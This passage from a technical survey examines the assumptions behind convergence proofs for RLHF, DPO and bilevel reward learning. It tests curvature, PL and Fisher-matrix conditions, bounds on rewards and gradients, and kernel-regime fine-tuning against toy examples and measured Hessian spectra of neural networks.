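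The guarantee again concerns a stationary point, this time of the penalised objective. Shen and colleagues prove that local and global minima of that objective approximately solve the original problem, but a stationary point may be neither. In their RLHF experiments on three Atari games, with labels computed from the game's score, the method's final performance matched that of standard deep RLHF on Seaquest and exceeded it on BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man.

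### A global guarantee "with neural parametrization"

The bilevel results so far guarantee at most stationarity. In *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization*, Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024) go further and bound how far the upper objective is from its best value. They call this the first such result for RLHF with neural networks.

Their algorithm estimates the hypergradient from two policies. One maximises the return $J$, and the other maximises $J$ plus $s$ times the upper objective, where $s$ is small. The difference between the reward gradients under the two policies, divided by $s$, approximates the indirect term. The method, which they take from Kwon and colleagues (2024), works like a finite difference. A smaller $s$ reduces the bias, which is of order $s$, but magnifies every error in the two policies by $1/s$.

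Much of the work in the theorem falls to the assumptions:

| Condition | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Upper objective | Smooth, and its gap from the optimum is at most a constant times the length of its gradient | Assumed |
| Return plus $s$ times the upper objective | The same | Assumed |
| Return | Its gap is at most a constant times the length of its gradient, plus an approximation error | Derived |
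| Gradients of the policy's log probabilities | Bounded and Lipschitz | Assumed |
| Fisher matrix | All eigenvalues at least $\mu_F>0$, for every policy | Assumed |
| Reward gradients | Bounded and Lipschitz | Assumed |
| Distance to the best policy parameters | At most $L'$ times the gap in return | Assumed |
| Reward class | Contains the maximiser of the upper objective | Assumed |
| Upper gradient noise | Bounded variance | Assumed |
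| Policy and value networks | Small approximation errors | Assumed; the errors stay in the bound |

The first condition, which Gaur and colleagues call weak gradient domination, is $\|\nabla\Phi\|\ge\sqrt{\mu_1}\,|\Phi-\Phi^*|$. Mei and colleagues proved the same type of inequality for tabular policies, but here the constant is fixed. The condition implies that every stationary point is a global optimum, so a guarantee of convergence to a stationary point becomes a guarantee of convergence to a global optimum.

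For the return, Gaur and colleagues do derive the inequality, and the one-step case shows how. Let $A(y)$ be the reward of a response minus the policy's average reward. The shortfall $J^*-J$ is the average of $A$ over the responses of the best policy. Let $\mathcal I$ be the Fisher matrix, the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta^\top$, which measures how strongly the policy reacts to a change of parameters in each direction. If $A(y)$ is close to $w^\top\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ with $w=\mathcal I^{-1}\nabla J$, and no log-probability gradient is longer than $M$, then

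$$J^*-J\;\le\;M\|w\|+\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}\;\le\;\frac{M}{\mu_F}\,\|\nabla J\|+\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ is the mean squared error of the approximation. The lower bound on the Fisher matrix is essential here, and redundant parameters violate it. No comparable argument supports the inequality for the upper objective, which involves the reward network, the policy's response to it and human preferences all at once. The theorem lists only the other groups of assumptions, but its proof uses this one too.

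The assumption about distances conflicts with smoothness. Near an interior maximum, a smooth return falls short of its best value by at most $\tfrac L2\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. The assumption requires $\|\theta-\theta^*\|\le L'(J^*-J)$. Together, these bounds imply that no other parameters lie within $2/(LL')$ of $\theta^*$, which is false for a continuous parameter. Bounding the squared distance by a multiple of $J^*-J$ would remove the conflict, but by the paper's accounting it would raise the sample count from $\epsilon^{-7/2}$ to about $\epsilon^{-13/2}$.

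The published bound of $\epsilon^{-7/2}$ samples is for reducing the *squared* gap below $\epsilon$. It is the product of $\epsilon^{-1/2}$ reward updates, $\epsilon^{-1}$ policy steps per update, and $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples per policy step. If the constants are 1, reaching a gap of 0.1 ($\epsilon=0.01$) takes $10^7$ samples, and reaching a gap of 0.01 ($\epsilon=10^{-4}$) takes $10^{14}$.

More samples don't remove the approximation errors or a term of order $m^{-1/6}D^7$, where the value network has $D$ layers of $m$ units. If the hidden constant is 1, a two-layer network needs more than $4\times10^{24}$ units per layer to bring that term below 0.01. The result covers neural networks in that neither the reward nor the policy has to be linear or tabular, but the bound is vacuous for networks of any practical size unless the constant is tiny.

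Reaching the optimum wouldn't guarantee the right reward either. Gaur and colleagues score the reward model by the probability it gives to the observed label, whereas maximum likelihood uses the logarithm of that probability. If a response wins 60% of comparisons and the model predicts that it wins with probability $P$, the average score is $0.6P+0.4(1-P)$, which rises until $P=1$. The best reward under this objective therefore exaggerates every preference as far as the bounds on rewards allow.

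### Why some condition is unavoidable

Strong assumptions about the lower level recur in this literature because, as Gaur and colleagues note, bilevel problems with a non-convex lower level are computationally intractable in general. They cite a 2021 result by Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis on min-max problems, the special case in which the lower level maximises exactly what the upper level minimises. A method that solved all bilevel problems efficiently would therefore solve all min-max problems efficiently too.

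The lower level requires a global optimum, and finding one for an arbitrary non-convex function can require an exhaustive search. Bilevel problems add a second difficulty, which remains even if the optimum is known, because a small change in the learned reward can make the optimum jump. Suppose there are two responses and no KL penalty. If the learned reward favors the first response by 0.001, the best policy always gives the first, and if it favors the second by 0.001, the best policy always gives the second. $\Phi$ then has a step, which a gradient method cannot detect in advance. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the same change in reward moves the probability of the first response only from 50.25% to 49.75%.

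The penalty doesn't help if the policy class is too narrow. Suppose a network can produce a formal style or a casual style but no mixture of the two. A tiny change in the reward can still switch the best available policy from one to the other. PL conditions, eigenvalue gaps and Fisher bounds exclude such jumps or ensure that gradient steps can reach the optimum.

The hardness results concern the worst case, and they don't show that any particular one of these conditions is necessary. The KL-penalised tabular problem is non-convex in its scores, yet it has a closed-form solution that varies smoothly with the reward. A theorem for language models needs a condition that excludes the hard cases and that large networks satisfy, and none of the conditions above has been shown to meet both requirements.

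### Making the training run part of the problem

*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) does without the PL condition, the unique optimum and the inverse Hessian by changing the upper objective. Its setting includes a constraint, such as a limit on a learned measure of harm, which makes the exact lower-level optimum even less likely to be unique or to vary smoothly. The paper therefore replaces that optimum with the policy that a fixed, randomised training algorithm returns. The new upper objective is the expected loss of that policy, which is well defined even if the lower level has many optima.

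To differentiate it, they randomise the rewards used in training. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 0.6 becomes +2 with probability 65% and −2 with probability 35%, which still averages 0.6. The reward parameters now affect training only through the odds of these coin tosses. Once all the tosses have landed, the final policy no longer depends on $\phi$, and the gradient of the new objective $\tilde\Phi$ is

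$$\nabla\tilde\Phi(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\phi F+(F-c)\sum_j\nabla_\phi\log P_\phi(\text{toss}_j)\Big],$$

where $c$ is a baseline that reduces noise. This is the policy-gradient formula with an entire training run in the place of a single action. The constraint signals go through the same encoding.

Every toss adds a term to the sum, so the noise in this estimate grows in proportion to the length of a run, as does the smoothness constant of $\tilde\Phi$. Saxena and Aggarwal prove that order $\epsilon^{-8}$ interactions, up to logarithms, bring the average squared gradient below $\epsilon$. The returned policy then comes within order $\epsilon$ of the best reward and of satisfying the constraint, apart from an error that depends on the policy class. With constants of 1, $\epsilon=0.1$ takes $10^8$ interactions and $\epsilon=0.01$ takes $10^{16}$.

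The new objective is closer to practice than the exact one, since developers deploy the result of a finite run. It also depends on the optimiser's settings, so changing the step size or the number of steps changes which rewards count as good. The critic needs a simulator that can restart from any state a trajectory has visited. This is easy for text because a model can continue any prefix. As in the earlier work, the Fisher matrix must have eigenvalues of at least $\mu_F$ at every parameter setting. This condition now supports the lower-level guarantee on its own, without PL, but the result is still convergence to a stationary point rather than a global optimum.

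| Result | Model class | Main assumptions | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Policy with a unique optimal parameter setting | PL, Hessian eigenvalues away from zero, bounded rewards, exact gradients and Hessians | Average squared hypergradient of order $1/T$ |
| Jia | Parametric policy and reward | Strongly convex policy loss, bounded rewards and log probabilities | Average squared gradient of order $1/K+1/\beta^2$, plus a noise term |
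| Yang, Gao and Yuan | Tabular policy | Entropy penalty, discount factor below 1 | Stationary point in order $1/\epsilon$ updates with exact gradients |
| Shen and colleagues | Finite states and actions | Smoothness, accurate inner solver, one step or all states reachable | Stationary point of the penalised objective in about $\lambda/\epsilon$ updates |
| Gaur and colleagues | General reward and policy, neural value network | Weak gradient domination of the upper objective, Fisher matrix bounded below, realizability | Squared gap of the upper objective below $\epsilon$ with $\epsilon^{-7/2}$ samples, plus approximation errors |
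| Saxena and Aggarwal | General policy, finite actions | Fisher matrix bounded below, bounded and smooth rewards, a policy that satisfies the constraint with room to spare | Stationary point of a surrogate objective and a near-optimal policy for the learned reward, with about $\epsilon^{-8}$ interactions |

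## Do neural networks have the curvature that the proofs require?

Strong convexity, the PL condition, a unique optimum and a lower bound on the Fisher matrix are all assumptions about curvature. A network with two weights is enough to violate the first three, and even a tabular softmax policy violates the fourth.

### A network with two weights

Take again the toy network whose margin is the product of two weights, here called $a$ and $b$. The logistic loss for one comparison and its gradient are

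$$f(a,b)=\log\big(1+e^{-ab}\big),\qquad \nabla f=-\sigma(-ab)\,(b,\,a).$$

The PL condition fails at the origin, where the gradient is zero but the loss is $\log 2\approx0.693$, because the loss approaches zero for large weights of the same sign. The loss is also not convex, since it is 0.313 at $(1,1)$ and at $(-1,-1)$ but 0.693 halfway between them. The Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues $+\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$, so the origin is a saddle point.

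At $a=0$ and $b=B$, the second derivative with respect to $a$ is $B^2/4$, which is 25 at $B=10$ and 2,500 at $B=100$, so no single smoothness constant holds for all weights. Starting points like this are common in practice because LoRA starts with one of its two matrices at zero and the other at random values.

If the labels disagree, with the first response winning 73% of the time, the average loss is lowest wherever $ab=1$. This is a curve, so no minimum is isolated. The points $(1,1)$ and $(2,\tfrac12)$ both lie on it, but their midpoint has a product of 1.125 and therefore a higher loss. The same happens for any two points on the same branch, however close together, so the loss isn't convex even in a tiny neighbourhood of a minimum. The PL condition does hold close to the curve, with a constant of about $\sigma'(1)(a^2+b^2)$, which is never below 0.39. Only the saddle at the origin prevents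 it from holding everywhere.

Gradient descent nearly always works on this network, even though the usual proofs don't apply to it. Near the origin, with $a=b$, gradient flow on the original loss multiplies both weights by $e^{t/2}$ in time $t$, so weights of 0.001 grow to 1 in about 14 units of time. Gradient flow ends at the saddle only if it starts exactly on the line $a=-b$.

### Redundant parameters

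The two-weight network has a redundancy, since doubling $a$ and halving $b$ changes nothing. Softmax policies have one too, even in tabular form. Add the same constant $c$ to the scores of all responses to a prompt, and every probability stays the same. The average reward $J$ then satisfies $J(\theta+c\mathbf 1)=J(\theta)$ for every $c$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. Differentiating with respect to $\theta$ and then $c$ gives

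$$\nabla^2J(\theta)\,\mathbf 1=0.$$

The Hessian therefore has a zero eigenvalue at every parameter setting. For one prompt, the Fisher matrix in the scores is $\operatorname{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top$. Multiplying it by $\mathbf 1$ gives $\pi-\pi=0$, so it also has a zero eigenvalue. A KL penalty doesn't remove either zero eigenvalue, because the penalty depends only on the probabilities.

This contradicts two assumptions in the bilevel proofs. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the Hessian's eigenvalues are bounded away from zero and that the optimal $\theta$ is unique. They say uniqueness requires a tabular or softmax policy, but if one setting of a softmax policy's scores is optimal, so is a whole line of settings. Gaur and colleagues, and later Saxena and Aggarwal, assume a positive lower bound on the Fisher matrix. Gaur and colleagues attribute the loss of strong convexity to neural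 networks and describe the tabular problem as strongly convex. With a KL penalty, the tabular problem is strongly convex if the parameters are the probabilities, but not if they are softmax scores.

Transformers have many more redundancies. The last layer computes each token's score as the inner product of a hidden vector with that token's row of the unembedding matrix. Adding one fixed vector to all the rows shifts every score by the same amount, which gives 4,096 flat directions in a model of width 4,096. (In models that use the same matrix for input embeddings, the shift would also change the input, so this redundancy disappears.)

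Attention adds far more. A head multiplies its input by a value matrix $W_V$ and then by an output matrix $W_O$, and only the product matters. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) gives the transformation: for any invertible matrix $G$, replace

$$W_V\to G\,W_V,\qquad W_O\to W_O\,G^{-1}.$$

A head with 128 dimensions has $128^2=16{,}384$ flat directions of this kind, and a model with 32 layers of 32 such heads has about 17 million. Many recent models let several heads share one value matrix. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves that the redundancy remains in these models, with one free choice of $G$ per group of heads. With eight groups per layer, there are still about 4 million flat directions. Query and key matrices have a similar freedom, although rotary position encodings remove most of it. Swapping two heads also leaves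 the model's output unchanged, but *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out that a swap is a discrete change, so it creates no flat direction.

It would be natural to think that gradient descent wastes effort on these directions. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) proves otherwise. The loss doesn't change along a symmetry direction, so its gradient has no component there. In a small attention model, the measured component was $2.7\times10^{-16}$, which is rounding error, compared with 0.35 for random matrices. (Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales each coordinate separately, so its steps can drift along flat directions.)

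### What a repair achieves

The simplest repair is to remove the redundant parameters, for instance by fixing one response's score at zero. Another is weight decay, which adds a penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$ and so prefers one of the equivalent settings. For a model with the dimensions above, the two repairs have these effects:

| Redundancy | Flat directions | Removing parameters | Weight decay |
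|---|---|---|---|
| Common shift of a prompt's scores | 1 per prompt | Fix one score at zero | Selects the scores that sum to zero |
| Common shift of the unembedding rows | 4,096 | Fix one row at zero | Selects the rows that sum to zero |
| Invertible change between value and output matrices | 16,384 per head | Train the product, limited to rank 128 | Leaves 8,128 per head |

The last entry comes from rotations. If $G$ is a rotation, neither matrix's norm changes, so the penalty is the same for the rotated version and the original.

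*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) shows for small networks that the ordinary Hessian must have zero eigenvalues wherever a continuous symmetry acts, even if the loss curves upward in every direction that changes the network's function. Removing the redundant parameters can restore positive curvature at a minimum of the loss, but the proofs need a positive lower bound on curvature that holds for every policy. With one score fixed, the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix can't exceed the probability of the least likely remaining response. For a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000, that probability is at most about 0.00002, and some policies make it arbitrarily close to zero, so no such bound exists.

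Training the product of two matrices works well in the two-weight network, because the loss is convex and smooth in the single number $m=ab$, but it has drawbacks for an attention head. The product of $W_O$ and $W_V$ has 16.8 million entries, while the two factors together have about 1 million. The product's rank is also limited, and *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* notes that one must either enforce this limit or accept a different family of models. The set of matrices that satisfy the limit isn't convex, because the average of two matrices of rank 128 can have rank 256.

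Weight decay turns the scaling curves of the two-weight network into isolated minima. At $\lambda=0.1$, the minima are at $a=b=1.48$ and $a=b=-1.48$, and the loss is strongly convex near each. But the origin remains a saddle, and PL still fails there. A penalty of $\lambda=0.5$ or more removes the saddle by making the origin the only minimum, so the network learns nothing. Weight decay also doesn't change the Fisher matrix, which depends on the policy and not on the loss.

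The inverse Hessian in the hypergradient is an easier problem to fix. It multiplies the mixed derivative of the lower objective and the gradient of the upper loss with respect to the policy, and neither has a component along a symmetry direction. One can therefore invert the Hessian on the other directions alone and get the same hypergradient. But this works only if symmetry accounts for all the zero eigenvalues, and measurements of large networks give little reason to expect a clear gap between zero and the other eigenvalues.

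### Measured curvature

No computer can store the Hessian of a language model, but multiplying it by a vector takes roughly as much compute as two gradient computations. By repeating these multiplications, researchers can estimate the distribution of its eigenvalues. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 multiplications per checkpoint on a 150-million-parameter language model, which was enough to resolve eigenvalues down to about a millionth of the largest.

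The spectrum often had two parts. The first was a group of large eigenvalues, about as many as there were tokens in the vocabulary, which belonged mostly to the unembedding layer. The second was a long tail of smaller eigenvalues that shrank as a power of their rank, with an exponent of about 0.65 for the Hessian. Strong convexity would require the tail to level off at a positive value, and it shows no sign of doing so.

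Meterez and colleagues also found that the Hessian had negative eigenvalues at every stage of training they examined. When they accounted for Adam's rescaling of the parameters, the negative eigenvalues were as large in magnitude as the positive ones at a batch size of 64, and considerably larger at 1,024. These negative eigenvalues came almost entirely from the first layer of the feed-forward blocks. The researchers suggest that the cause is neurons that almost never activate. Adam's rescaling becomes extreme for such neurons, so some of this negative curvature may come more from the optimizer than from the loss.

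Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, extended such measurements to OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters and found very large negative eigenvalues. The estimate is rough because it used only ten multiplications and text sequences of 64 tokens. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the model had trained on that text. Granziol and Juarev call their plot only indicative.

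The curvature depends on whether the model was trained on the text used to measure it. *HessFormer* (2025) measured the curvature of the Pythia models, whose training data are public. On that data, the negative eigenvalues disappeared once the sample was large enough, but large ones remained on a dataset the models had not trained on. Fine-tuning usually begins on new data, so its starting point probably resembles the second case.

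Granziol and Juarev also tested whether each layer's curvature can be treated separately, as several practical methods do. Using a 1.3-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on code, they multiplied the Hessian by a random vector and compared the result with an approximation that ignores interactions between layers. The error was 1.2 times as large as the true result, so approximating it as zero would have been more accurate. A proof of good curvature for the last layer alone is therefore weak evidence about training the whole network.

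These spectra are all for next-token prediction. The DPO Hessian also contains the network's own curvature, with a large coefficient at the start of training, so there is no reason to expect DPO to be more convex.

### Wide networks and the tangent kernel

A proof doesn't need convexity if PL holds along the path that training takes. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) starts from the point illustrated by the two-weight example. If a network has more parameters than outputs to fit, its perfect solutions typically form a curved surface, so the loss isn't convex near any of them. Belkin's review *Fit without fear* (2021) concludes that even local convexity cannot be the basis for analysing such networks, but that PL is compatible with curved surfaces of minima.

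Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the network's output on example $i$ with respect to the parameters. The tangent kernel is the matrix of inner products $K_{ij}=g_i^\top g_j$. With squared loss $\mathcal L=\tfrac12\|r\|^2$, where $r$ is the vector of errors, the gradient is $\sum_i r_ig_i$, and so

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2=\tfrac12\,r^\top K\,r\;\ge\;\lambda_{\min}(K)\,\mathcal L.$$

The smallest eigenvalue of $K$ is therefore a PL constant. In the two-weight network with one example, $K$ is the number $a^2+b^2$, which is zero only at the origin. Liu and colleagues argue from parameter counting that when parameters far outnumber examples, $K$ typically has a zero eigenvalue only on a very thin set of parameter settings.

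They then prove that wide networks avoid this set near a random starting point. The second derivatives of the output shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the width, so $K$ barely changes within a ball of fixed radius. If $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ is positive at the centre, it stays positive throughout the ball. Gradient descent then converges geometrically to a perfect solution if the ball is large enough to contain one.

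The ratio of parameters to data is more favourable in preference optimization than in pretraining. Pretraining has to fit every token of a huge dataset, while DPO on 100,000 comparisons has to fit only 100,000 margins, far fewer than the number of parameters in any large model.

With the logistic loss, however, consistent labels allow zero loss only at infinite margins, so no ball contains a perfect solution. If two labellers disagree about the same pair, the two margins are exact opposites, so no network can fit both labels and $K$ has a zero eigenvalue. PL can still hold if one measures the loss from the best achievable value, as it did near the curve $ab=1$, but $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ no longer gives the constant.

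Fine-tuning also has a different starting point, a pretrained network instead of random weights. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the tangent kernel also stays stable from a pretrained start, for networks that include transformer decoders, if the width is large enough. Whether today's models are wide enough has to be tested empirically.

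### Is fine-tuning in the kernel regime?

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) makes this question precise. Training is in the kernel regime if the network's output changes as its linear approximation predicts and the gradients $g_i$ stay close to their starting values. The paper proves that both hold for very wide models, provided that, as the width grows, the pretrained model comes to solve the new task almost perfectly before any fine-tuning when given a suitable prompt. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output then starts near zero, and the model hardly needs to change.

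Preference optimization doesn't meet this condition. At the start of DPO, every implicit reward is zero, and the derivative of the loss with respect to a pair's log odds has size $\beta/2$ regardless of the network's width. Reward models usually have a new, randomly initialised output layer in place of the unembedding, and Malladi and colleagues note that tasks with such a layer can't satisfy the condition either. Training could still be in the kernel regime, but this theorem doesn't prove that it is.

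Malladi and colleagues tested 14 classification tasks on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model, using 16 or 64 examples per label. Eight consistently showed kernel behaviour. On film reviews with 16 examples per label, a classifier built from the starting kernel reached 88.3% accuracy, and fine-tuning reached 89.0%. On sorting questions by type, the kernel classifier reached 56.0% and fine-tuning reached 80.3%. The prompt for that task was just a colon, and the other tasks that failed also tended to have awkward prompts.

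Malladi and colleagues used generous criteria. A task passed the linearity test if the linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, a threshold they chose by hand. On news topics, the kernel classifier did well, but fine-tuning with Adam left the kernel regime. They suggest that this happened because they had chosen the learning rate for accuracy, and the most accurate one was large.

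Their analysis also covers LoRA. If full fine-tuning with stochastic gradient descent is in the kernel regime, then LoRA with a high enough rank has nearly the same kernel. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, measured the approximation for LoRA directly, again on RoBERTa-base. They added a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from the pretrained weights, and compared the fine-tuned model with its linear approximation. On film reviews:

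| Penalty $\lambda$ | Distance moved | KL divergence from the linear approximation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 91.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 93.0% |
| 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% |

A stronger penalty brings the two models closer, as the theory predicts, and accuracy falls only slightly unless the penalty is extreme. But the models still differ noticeably. For a single yes-or-no prediction, a KL divergence of 0.32 is equivalent to one model giving a probability of 90% and the other 53%. On a second task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the divergence was smaller, at 0.11 with the strongest penalty and 0.21 with none.

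Evidence from larger or generative models is mixed. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that a language model's tangent kernel changes during fine-tuning, but its main directions stay stable. Training seems mostly to strengthen features the model already has. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) reports a check for kernel behaviour on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, although its theory concerns the output layer.

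The most encouraging evidence comes from Meterez and colleagues, who replaced a 150-million-parameter model with its linear approximation at various checkpoints during pretraining and continued training from there. From the checkpoint at 10% of training, the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within a tenth for at most 0.3% of the total token budget. From the checkpoint at 90%, it did so for the entire next 10%, at all three batch sizes. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model, so it may behave like late pretraining. But preference optimization changes the data and the objective, which the experiment kept the same. DPO also requires large changes in the output. At $\beta=0.1$, an implicit reward lead of 1 requires the log odds between the two responses to move by 10.

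Even if fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime, the guaranteed convergence rate depends on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues found this eigenvalue "almost always close to zero", although they used only 32 examples. They added a small constant to every eigenvalue, which lowers the ratio of the largest to the smallest, and measured ratios from about 10 to 11,618, depending on the task and the layers trained.

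For a linearised network with logistic loss and margins no larger than $M$, each step is guaranteed to reduce the loss by at least a fraction of about $2e^{-M}$ divided by that ratio. At $M=5$ and a ratio of 11,618, this guarantees that the loss halves about every 600,000 steps. Actual training can be much faster if little of the error lies in the directions with small eigenvalues, but the PL condition doesn't account for this.

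## Are rewards, gradients and smoothness constants bounded in large models?

The PL condition and strong convexity bound the curvature of the loss from below. Convergence proofs also need upper bounds on rewards, on gradients and on how fast gradients change. In a large model, such an upper bound may fail, hold only with a constant too large to be useful, or hold because the training code enforces it.

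### Rewards

A reward model usually computes the reward as $r=w^\top h+b$, where $h$ is the network's last hidden vector. In a model of width 4,096, the normalisation layer before the output gives $h$ a length of about 64, so every reward lies within $64\|w\|$ of $b$. But nothing limits the size of $w$, and if the training pairs have consistent winners, the logistic loss keeps falling as $w$ grows.

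Developers can bound rewards by clipping them, for example to $[-5,5]$, but then all responses that score above 5 get the same reward. They can also subtract the batch's mean reward and divide by its standard deviation, so that no reward in a batch of 64 can exceed $\sqrt{63}\approx7.9$. However, a response's reward then depends on the other responses in the batch, whereas the theorems assume a fixed reward function. Rewards from automatic checkers that give 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one are already bounded.

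None of these methods bounds the true reward $r^*$, which determines the $e^B$ factor in reward learning. Clipping also leaves the KL penalty unbounded, because the log ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ has no limit.

### Log ratios and probabilities

The log ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens. If training raises the log probability of each of 500 tokens by 0.1, the log ratio is 50 and the implicit reward at $\beta=0.1$ is 5. DPO doesn't stop this growth when labels are consistent. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Fisch and colleagues that implicit rewards tend towards infinite magnitude.

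Any fixed weights give a bound on the implicit reward, but it is far too loose. Suppose hidden vectors have length 64 and each token's row of the unembedding matrix has length 1. Every score then lies between −64 and 64, so each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a log probability of at least −139. For 500 tokens the lower bound is about −69,000, which allows an implicit reward of 6,900 at $\beta=0.1$.

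A lower bound on probabilities also hides inside the RLHF theorem of Nika and colleagues. Their policy-stage error shrinks as $e^{-t}$ in the main text, but the appendix has $e^{-Ct}$ at the largest permitted step size, with

$$C=\frac1Y\exp\Big(-\frac1\beta-4\Big(B+\frac1\beta\Big)\sqrt Y\Big).$$

Here $Y$ is the number of possible responses, $B$ bounds the initial policy parameters, and $C$ is a lower bound on every response's probability during training. With only four responses, $B=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the value of $C$ is about $7\times10^{-44}$, and the theorem guarantees that the error halves every $10^{43}$ steps.

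### Score functions and gradient noise

Policy-gradient proofs usually assume a bound on the score function $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. This assumption holds for a tabular softmax policy, where the gradient is a one-hot vector minus the probability vector and its length never exceeds $\sqrt2$. For an unembedding matrix, the gradient for one token is the outer product of such a vector with the final hidden state $h$, so if $h$ has length 64, the gradient's length can reach $64\sqrt2\approx91$. Over 500 tokens, the total can reach about 45,000 if all the gradients point the same way, or about 2,000 if they are perpendicular. In earlier layers, the gradient also depends on the weights of the layers above, and no single bound holds for all weights.

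Gradient noise is easier to bound in DPO. The gradient for one pair is $\beta\sigma(-z)$ times the gradient of the log odds, and the sigmoid never exceeds 1, so a bound on the score function also bounds the noise. Policy gradients multiply the score by a reward, so their noise also depends on the size of the reward. The hypergradient of Chakraborty and colleagues multiplies the loss of a whole trajectory by a sum of terms, one for each step, so its noise can grow with the trajectory's length.

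Reusing old samples adds another source of noise. To correct for changes in the policy since it generated a response, the estimator weights the response by $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}}$, which is a product of per-token ratios. Suppose the logs of these ratios vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 500 tokens, their sum has a standard deviation of about 2.2. If the sum is roughly normal and the average weight is 1, the variance of the weight is about 150. Doubling the per-token standard deviation to 0.2 raises that variance to almost 500 million.

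In practice, this noise looks heavy-tailed, with a few enormous values dominating the average. *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues, 2020) found heavy-tailed gradient noise when training the text model BERT and nearly Gaussian noise when training an image classifier. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (Garg, Zhanson and colleagues, 2021) studied control tasks rather than language models, and found that PPO's gradients became more heavy-tailed as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data. For fixed weights and a finite dataset, the variance is always finite, so the assumption technically holds, but its constant can be so large that the guarantee has no practical value.

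### Lipschitz in the input, Lipschitz in the parameters

A function is Lipschitz if, for some constant $K$, its output changes at most $K$ times as much as its argument. Lipschitz research on transformers mostly covers changes in the model's input, because these matter for robustness. Optimization proofs, however, require a bound on how much the gradient changes with the parameters.

Standard attention fails even the input version. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, prove this by looking at a token whose vector is zero. In one dimension, attention replaces token $x_i$ by

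$$f_i=\sum_jP_{ij}x_j,\qquad P_{ij}\propto e^{a\,x_ix_j},$$

where $a$ is the product of the query and key weights. At $x_i=0$ all the weights $P_{ij}$ are equal and $f_i$ is the mean of the inputs. The derivative of $f_i$ with respect to $x_i$ is $a$ times the variance of the inputs, plus $1/N$ for $N$ tokens. With inputs $0$, $r$ and $-r$ and $a=1$, it equals 1 at $r=1$, 67 at $r=10$ and 6,667 at $r=100$. The further apart the other tokens are, the faster a small change in $x_i$ moves all the attention to one of them.

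Restricting the inputs to a bounded region restores the property, since any continuously differentiable function is Lipschitz on a closed and bounded set. The constant still depends on the region, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that known bounds for attention grow with both sequence length and input norm. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the restriction is mild in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite. Normalisation layers also help by keeping the vectors that enter attention at a roughly fixed length, but they can have large Lipschitz constants themselves. For example, a layer that divides by $\sqrt{\text{mean}(x^2)+10^{-5}}$ multiplies small changes near zero by 316.

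Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih also propose a version of attention based on distances instead of inner products. If queries and keys share a matrix, it is Lipschitz for all inputs, with a bound of order $\sqrt N\log N$.

Bounded inputs don't bound the derivatives with respect to the parameters. If $a=w_Kw_Q$ in the one-dimensional example and the inputs are fixed, the derivative of $f_i$ with respect to $w_K$ is $w_Qx_i$ times the variance of the inputs under the attention weights. At $w_K=0$ this derivative grows without limit as $w_Q$ grows, and the second derivative generally contains $w_Q^2$. A theorem about input robustness therefore can't give the smoothness constant of a training loss.

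### A published constant in numbers

In the DPO theorem of Nika and colleagues, the smoothness constant $L=\beta^2e^{2\beta(B+J)}$ grows exponentially with $J$, which is $\beta$ times the largest absolute log odds between the two responses of a pair under the reference policy. The parameter bound $B$ must also grow with these log odds. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so a loglinear reference policy with log odds of 50 needs $B$ to be at least 25.

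Log odds of this size are common because they are calculated over whole responses. If tokens have an average log probability of −1, the log probabilities of a 200-token response and a 500-token response differ by 300.

| $\beta$ | Largest log odds under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Smallest $B$ | Published $L$ | Step size $1/L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 | 0.033 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 25 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
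| 0.1 | 300 | 150 | $4\times10^{13}$ | $2\times10^{-14}$ |
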